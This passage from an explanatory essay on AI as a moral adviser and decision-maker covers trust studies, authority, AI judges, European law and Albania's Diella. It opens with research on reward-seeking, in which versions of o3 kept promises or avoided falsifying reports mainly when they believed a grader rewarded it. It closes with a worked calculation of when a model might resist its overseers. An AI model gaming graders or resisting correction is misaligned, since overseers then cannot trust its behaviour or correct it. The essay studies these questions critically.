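The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. When both versions believed that honesty would be rewarded, the late one kept its promise 91 percent of the time and the early one 76 percent. Someone who tested them only in that condition would wrongly conclude that the late version was more honest.

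The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. A similar trend appeared with preferences unrelated to ethics, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or company leaders, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on average but weak or uncertain in some of the coding tests.

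The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The versions of o3 in these experiments had not been through safety training, and o3 is now an old model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, none of which involved moral advice, but the same problem could easily arise there. If raters like answers that sound compassionate, a model with compassionate values and a model that aims to please raters will both produce them, and the raters' approval won't distinguish the two. More training may not help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the research, that training against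 bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded.

Reward-seeking is another reason to distrust agreement between machines. Højmark and colleagues describe signs that models from several companies take account of their graders. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but if several models did learn to please similar graders, they would tend to agree whether or not the graders were right.

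### What is lost by deferring

Even if a machine had somehow been shown to be reliable about values, it might still seem odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because the machine had concluded it. Many philosophers find it odd to defer in this way even to a wise friend, though they see nothing odd in taking a physicist's word about states of matter.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why deference seems worse in ethics than elsewhere, which is particularly puzzling if there are moral facts for experts to know. One explanation she has explored is that we have no independent way to check who is good at finding those facts. If that is the whole explanation, deferring to an adviser about ethics should stop seeming worse once the adviser has proved reliable.

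Alison Hills thinks moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, would still be missing. Someone who understands why a lie was wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in similar cases. If she merely defers, she may have a true belief and act on it, but she doesn't act for the reasons that make the act right. Landes and colleagues mention other objections to deference, including that it limits moral growth and makes a person's convictions less authentic.

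These losses can matter less than the harm that deferring would prevent. Suppose a landlord sees nothing wrong with evicting a family in midwinter, but a friend whose moral judgement has always proved better than his tells him it would be cruel. If he defers, he will do the right thing without understanding why, but the family will keep their home. Most of us would want him to defer, because the family's home matters more than his moral growth. Hills's argument gives him a good reason to keep thinking about whether the eviction is wrong, but not to carry it out in the meantime.

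His lack of understanding still has practical disadvantages. He won't know whether the advice also applies to a tenant who is wrecking the building, and he is unlikely to notice if his friend gets a case wrong. A machine that is always available could make this worse, since he would rarely have to manage without it.

People can also take advice without deferring. Landes and colleagues imagine a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike, then reminds you that you want it only for a flat, paved ride to work. You can see for yourself that the bike is a bad choice, even if your friend knows little about your taste in bikes. A machine that offered moral reasons of this kind could improve its users' understanding, as long as they thought about them.

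### How people trust machines in practice

People say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, about 1,000 people in Britain read the same advice on life-and-death dilemmas from advisers described as either human or AI. They trusted the AI advisers less and would have blamed someone more for following an AI's advice. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human one, as if it had been right by luck.

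Participants also distrusted advisers of both kinds who endorsed killing one person as a means of saving others, for example by smothering a baby whose crying would lead soldiers to people in hiding. This matters for machines because people expect them to give such advice. In a later study, participants read about a man who could stop a bomb from killing five colleagues by killing another colleague himself. In other versions, the person choosing was a woman, or the bomb threatened about 1,000 people. Almost half the participants thought the adviser most likely to be AI was the one who answered "kill" in every version.

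Participants put the most trust in an adviser who answered "don't kill" in every version of the dilemma. They put significantly less trust in an adviser who switched to "kill" when 1,000 lives were at stake, although they agreed with both about equally. An adviser whose answer never changes is easier to predict, but people who judge machines this way may trust one less for responding to a difference that matters.

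People can agree with a machine's moral advice and still distrust the machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often refused to credit a robot adviser even when its advice matched their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may still value the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to assess advice from GPT-4 and from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57 percent preferred GPT-4's advice when asked to choose between them.

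People's ratings of an adviser are also a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Participants in Landes and colleagues' first experiment rated a human adviser as more reliable than an AI one, but the two had similar effects on their answers. In the second, 490 people first tried either a competent chatbot or a deliberately useless one, which told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Participants rated the useless chatbot much lower, but its later advice about a moral dilemma influenced them about as much as the competent one's, with no detectable difference between the two.

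The third experiment tested whether people were responding to the reasons instead. All 663 participants received selfish advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that a laptop might become sentient and resent a low price, backfired, moving people about 7 points towards the altruistic answer on a 100-point scale.

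Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough. This fits all three experiments, but people may also have learned little from the good reasons, since anyone selling a laptop can see the appeal of an extra $100. The dilemmas were minor, too, and people may examine advice more carefully when more depends on it.

People may also trust a machine too much because it seems neutral. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from politically partisan or neutral versions of GPT-4o. Participants performed better and were less biased in their evaluations with the partisan assistants than with the neutral ones. The benefit was greater when they encountered views opposed to their own. But they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones.

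The mismatch disappeared when people used two assistants, one leaning to each side of their own views. The researchers could detect the mismatch because they could measure how well people performed. Someone who asks a neutral-sounding machine whether to move a parent into a care home has no such measure, and may never find out that they trusted the machine too much.

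## When to let a machine decide

Unlike a belief, which mainly affects the person who holds it, a decision can bind people who never agreed to it. Bostrom proposed that people could delegate many decisions to a superintelligence, including some about values. To make those decisions, the machine would need both good judgement and practical authority, which is the standing to make decisions that bind other people.

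### Knowing best and having the right to decide

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is fairly favorable to letting machines decide. In his view, someone's authority over you is justified if you would better follow the reasons you already have by obeying their orders than by judging each case yourself.

Ten farmers who share a river that is running low each want a good harvest and enough water to last until autumn, but each has to guess how much the others will take. A program that measures the soil and the flow could set everyone's pumping hours. If the farmers do better by following it than by guessing, it passes Raz's test. Its schedule then replaces their own calculations, because a farmer who pumped for an extra hour whenever he disagreed would lose most of the benefit.

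The program has no such authority over a farmer who understands the river better than it does. Nor does it have authority over what the farmers plant, unless they would do better by obeying it on that too. Raz also thinks that deciding for yourself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly. For example, a program has no right to choose a woman's husband, even if it might choose a better one than she would.

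His test is hard to apply when people disagree about values. The ten farmers share two aims, so anyone can check whether the program achieves those aims. If one farmer would accept a smaller harvest to keep more trout in the river, the program also has to decide how much the trout are worth, and it has no track record on that question.

David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't justify power. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the would-be expert ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a smoker should stop, but he can't confiscate her cigarettes. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But he thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will always disagree about who the experts are. If a machine took the experts' place, people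 would disagree about which machine to use and who should train it.

Estlund's objection is strong for value judgements but weaker for judgements people can check. Few people would object if a mayor ordered an evacuation because a well-tested flood model predicted a disaster, since people of any outlook can inspect the model's record.

People can also give a machine authority by agreeing to it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, mentions an AI-driven platform from the American Arbitration Association for settling private disputes. If two companies name such a platform in their contract, they have answered Estlund's question themselves. A criminal defendant has made no such agreement, while a worker who must accept the platform to get a job has agreed, but less freely than the companies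 did.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries about rule by algorithms that citizens can't understand. He grants that algorithms may get better results than officials, but he thinks public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in them and understand them, and the most accurate system may be the hardest to understand. Most citizens can't understand tax law either, but they can hire someone who does and question the tax office in court. A language model can explain any decision in plain words, but as Posner said in his lecture, it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision.

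### Four roles for a machine

A machine's role determines how much authority it needs. The table shows a sensible way to assign responsibility in each role, though many countries have not yet settled this in law.

| Role | Who answers for errors | How someone can contest the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in argument: questions a person's reasoning but gives no verdict | The person who decides | Ask that person for reasons, and complain or appeal in the usual way |
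| Adviser: recommends a decision | The person who decides, and the supplier if the program was faulty | The same, with a right to see the recommendation |
| Decider subject to appeal | The institution that uses the machine, and whoever hears the appeal | Appeal to a person who can examine the case afresh and change the result |
| Final decider | The institution, or the lawmakers who gave the machine its power | Campaign to change the system, although the original decision stands |

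Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue for the first role in *Rage against the authority machines*. They want machines to ask questions until users see for themselves what matters, as a man might point out of the window instead of telling his friend that it is raining. Even an unreliable machine could help this way, just as a colleague's joke about bad statistics might lead a biologist to find a real mistake in her draft.

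Like the supporters of epistemic heed, they worry that relying on a machine's verdicts will weaken people's moral reasoning. But their standard is whether the machine gives its users better motives, and a patient cares more that the doctor makes the right decision than that the doctor becomes a better person. Questions also take time, which a surgeon may not have at 3 a.m., and a machine could steer people by choosing which questions to ask, without their noticing. The first role therefore seems best suited to decisions about a person's own life that can wait a day or two.

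In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) favour a program that advises hospital ethics committees and shows how much weight it gives to each value. If the program gives less weight to a patient's welfare than the committee would, the committee has to work out why it disagrees, and can then explain its decision better.

They are less hopeful that such a program would be more accurate than the committees whose verdicts it learned from, because no later test can show which treatments a committee should have stopped. The training cases may also be too easy for a program to learn much from them about whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

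A machine adviser can end up making the decisions without anyone intending it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that bureaucrats often protect themselves with procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody can identify a culprit. They suggest that the judgement of a provably disinterested machine could protect them even better. Letting officials overrule the machine may not help, because an official who does so takes the blame if things go wrong.

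Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a program is wrong to refuse a family a flat. The family would be better off if she overruled it. But if her managers blame her for her own mistakes and the program for its mistakes, she has a 30 percent chance of being blamed if she overrules it and none if she accepts its decision. The more people believe that the program is unbiased, the safer it is for her to use its decision as an excuse.

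One remedy is to hold officials responsible for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. This need not lead to more overrides, because officials would still have to answer for bad ones, and most judges who overrode the bail algorithm did worse than it did.

### One machine in every office

Many fallible people make different mistakes, but copies of one program make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit and can each apply at three offices. Officials wrongly refuse 10 percent of applications, and their mistakes are independent. The number of people whom all three offices refuse is

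100,000 × 0.1³ = 100

Now every office installs the same program, which wrongly refuses 5 percent of applicants. Since it gives the same answer everywhere, all three offices refuse the same 5,000 people. The program makes half as many mistakes on first applications, but it leaves 50 times as many people with no benefit.

Those 5,000 people will probably have something in common, such as irregular pay, that the program handles badly. Officials' mistakes aren't fully independent either. If every official distrusted applicants with foreign names, trying another office wouldn't help those applicants much. A shared program has the advantage that engineers can correct a mistake everywhere at once. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when every office makes the same decision.

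Jon Kleinberg, who worked on the bail study, and Manish Raghavan modelled a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same candidates, and each firm ranks them using either a shared algorithm or its own less accurate staff. When two firms use the algorithm, the second gets the next name on the same list, whereas its own staff would form a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can do better by using the algorithm, whatever the others do, and yet the firms together can hire worse employees than if they had all relied on their staff.

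If a machine's decisions can be appealed, the appeal should go to someone who makes different mistakes from the machine's. Appealing to another copy of the same model is nearly useless, because the copy will probably repeat the error.

If courts used several different models, the outcome of a case might depend on which model decided it. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave models the same cases of "efficient breach", where breaking a contract would be profitable even after paying compensation. One model advised breach 3.9 percent of the time and another did so every time. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some advise breach more often and others less often. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court or firm that buys a model is also choosing a philosophy of contract law.

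### Judges, rules and mercy

Courts are a good test of the fifth premise because judges make binding value judgements and must give reasons for them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

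Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Students in the earlier experiment had behaved the same way, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried rewording the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, with little or no success.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a less dramatic case. A passenger had been hurt in a car accident, and the court had to decide which of two states' laws applied. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time.

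That is barely better than tossing a coin between the two states, but the judges weren't necessarily guessing. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. In his lecture, Posner said the judges made plain factual or legal mistakes only occasionally. The case was also technical, so GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute over values.

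We could see the models' indifference to sympathy as freedom from bias or as a lack of mercy. A *Washington Post* column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' behaviour shows either fallibility or superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

Whether sympathy should affect a judgement probably depends on what arouses it. A judge who is lenient with a woman who stole food for her children is responding to something that makes the theft less blameworthy. But if he is lenient with a man because the man reminds him of his nephew, he is biased, and less likeable defendants will get harsher treatment for the same crime. In the war crimes case, the question was whether a lower court had decided correctly. A sympathetic description of the defendant had little bearing on that,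 so GPT-4o's insensitivity to it looks more like freedom from bias.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence that something is missing. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following the rules could conflict with justice. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

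A court could only partly solve this by telling the model when to be merciful, because judges need mercy mainly in cases that the rule writers did not foresee, and the people writing a model's instructions won't foresee all of them either. This is a serious limitation in the models tested, though newer ones may be better at weighing mercy against the rules.

Rigidity also has advantages. Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's, so a defendant's fate would depend less on who heard the case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that courts follow precedent partly so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them. Posner, less impressed by this consistency, noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because students also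 lack experience and knowledge that a model may have. As Posner and Saran recognise, whether the model is a better judge than the humans may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are for.

Some critics would object even to a machine that balanced law and mercy perfectly. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, describes a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. A machine might process her statement and apply the rules correctly, but a hearing is also meant to ensure that someone listens to her, explains how they took her arguments into account, and takes responsibility for the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a machine that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations between patterns in legal texts, not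 on the reasons a judicial decision requires.

Avery considers the reply that a ruling is valid law if it comes from a properly authorised procedure, whoever or whatever wrote it, but answers that such a ruling can still lack legitimacy in the eyes of the people it governs. Avery cites research suggesting that people see law as having less authority when a machine wrote it. One of Avery's own studies kept the text of a ruling about a public park the same and varied only the description of AI's part in producing it. But such attitudes may change as people get used to machines, and they don't show whether a machine's rulings deserve authority.

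The value of a human hearing probably also varies with the case. Many drivers would give up a hearing about a parking fine for a correct answer within a minute, as long as they could appeal, but few people would accept a prison sentence on those terms. Posner would have a person decide even when the arguments are evenly balanced: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### European limits on automated decisions

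European law mostly lets machines advise but restricts when they can decide. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the person explicitly consents, the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result, so a company can let a machine decide first but can't make its decision final.

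This rule would achieve little if a bank could avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the machine recommended. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed that loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

As MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* explains, the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats tools for public-sector decisions as high-risk and adds requirements for human oversight, transparency and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Rules like these can't ensure that the person they put in place thinks about the case. The official who fears blame for an override could satisfy them on paper and still accept everything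 the machine recommends.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website, and Rama gave it the title of minister.

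Rama's argument was close to the claim that a machine can be trusted because it is free from bias. He has called Albania a nation of cousins, where everyone knows someone. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that the minister, an avatar speaking from a screen, told parliament that, unlike people, it had no relatives to favour and no emotions to cloud its judgement. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

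Diella has decided very little, and there seems to be no evidence that it has awarded any tenders. Rama has said that the government is not delegating final decisions to it. A year after the appointment, El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear and that the government had never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were only just finished. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who should answer for anything Diella decides.

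On November 17, 2026, "Minister Diella" presented a new model of centralised procurement, according to the headline of Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. At the presentation, Rama said the government was now ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella is supposed to gather information about businesses from more than 40 public registers and oversee how officials write specifications and evaluate bids. But the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that humans will still make the decisions, which changes Diella's role, at least on paper, from final decider to adviser.

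Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that officials there rigged tenders for a criminal group, apparently in return for bribes. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this. But the case shows why a machine with no relatives to favour offers limited protection against corruption. A corrupt official could write a tender's specifications so that only a friend's company met them, and an impartial program would still choose that company.

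### Oversight before the model's own ethics

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety before its other ethical judgements during the present phase of AI development, even if it thinks the people overseeing it are wrong. By safety, Anthropic means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude can object, and it can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers or resist correction.

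Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A simple calculation shows why this could justify giving way even for a model that is usually right. Imagine that a model is right in 90 percent of its serious disagreements with its overseers. If it resists them when it is right, it prevents a harm of 1. If it resists when it is wrong, it causes a harm of 20, because nobody can correct it afterwards. The expected result of resisting is

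0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

With these figures, the model should resist only if it is right more than 20/21, or about 95 percent, of the time. Even a model that accurate would need a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, and its overseers would have no good way to check that estimate.

Critics object to the policy for opposite reasons. Some say that a model with good values will sometimes defer to people who are wrong, and that the overseers work largely for a private company. Estlund's question applies to Anthropic as well as Claude. The constitution lets Claude refuse unethical requests, including Anthropic's, and forbids it to help anyone seize illegitimate power, which partly addresses this objection. But Claude's refusal may not prevent the harm if the overseers can do it another way.

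Others think a model shouldn't have ethical commitments that compete with oversight. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that accepting correction should be an AI's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist. But such an AI would also serve bad overseers, since it would have no values of its own that might lead it to refuse.

Anthropic expects to give its models more independence as trust in them grows. That trust will need a better basis than good behaviour in training. The experiments with o3 showed that a model can behave well in training simply because it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.
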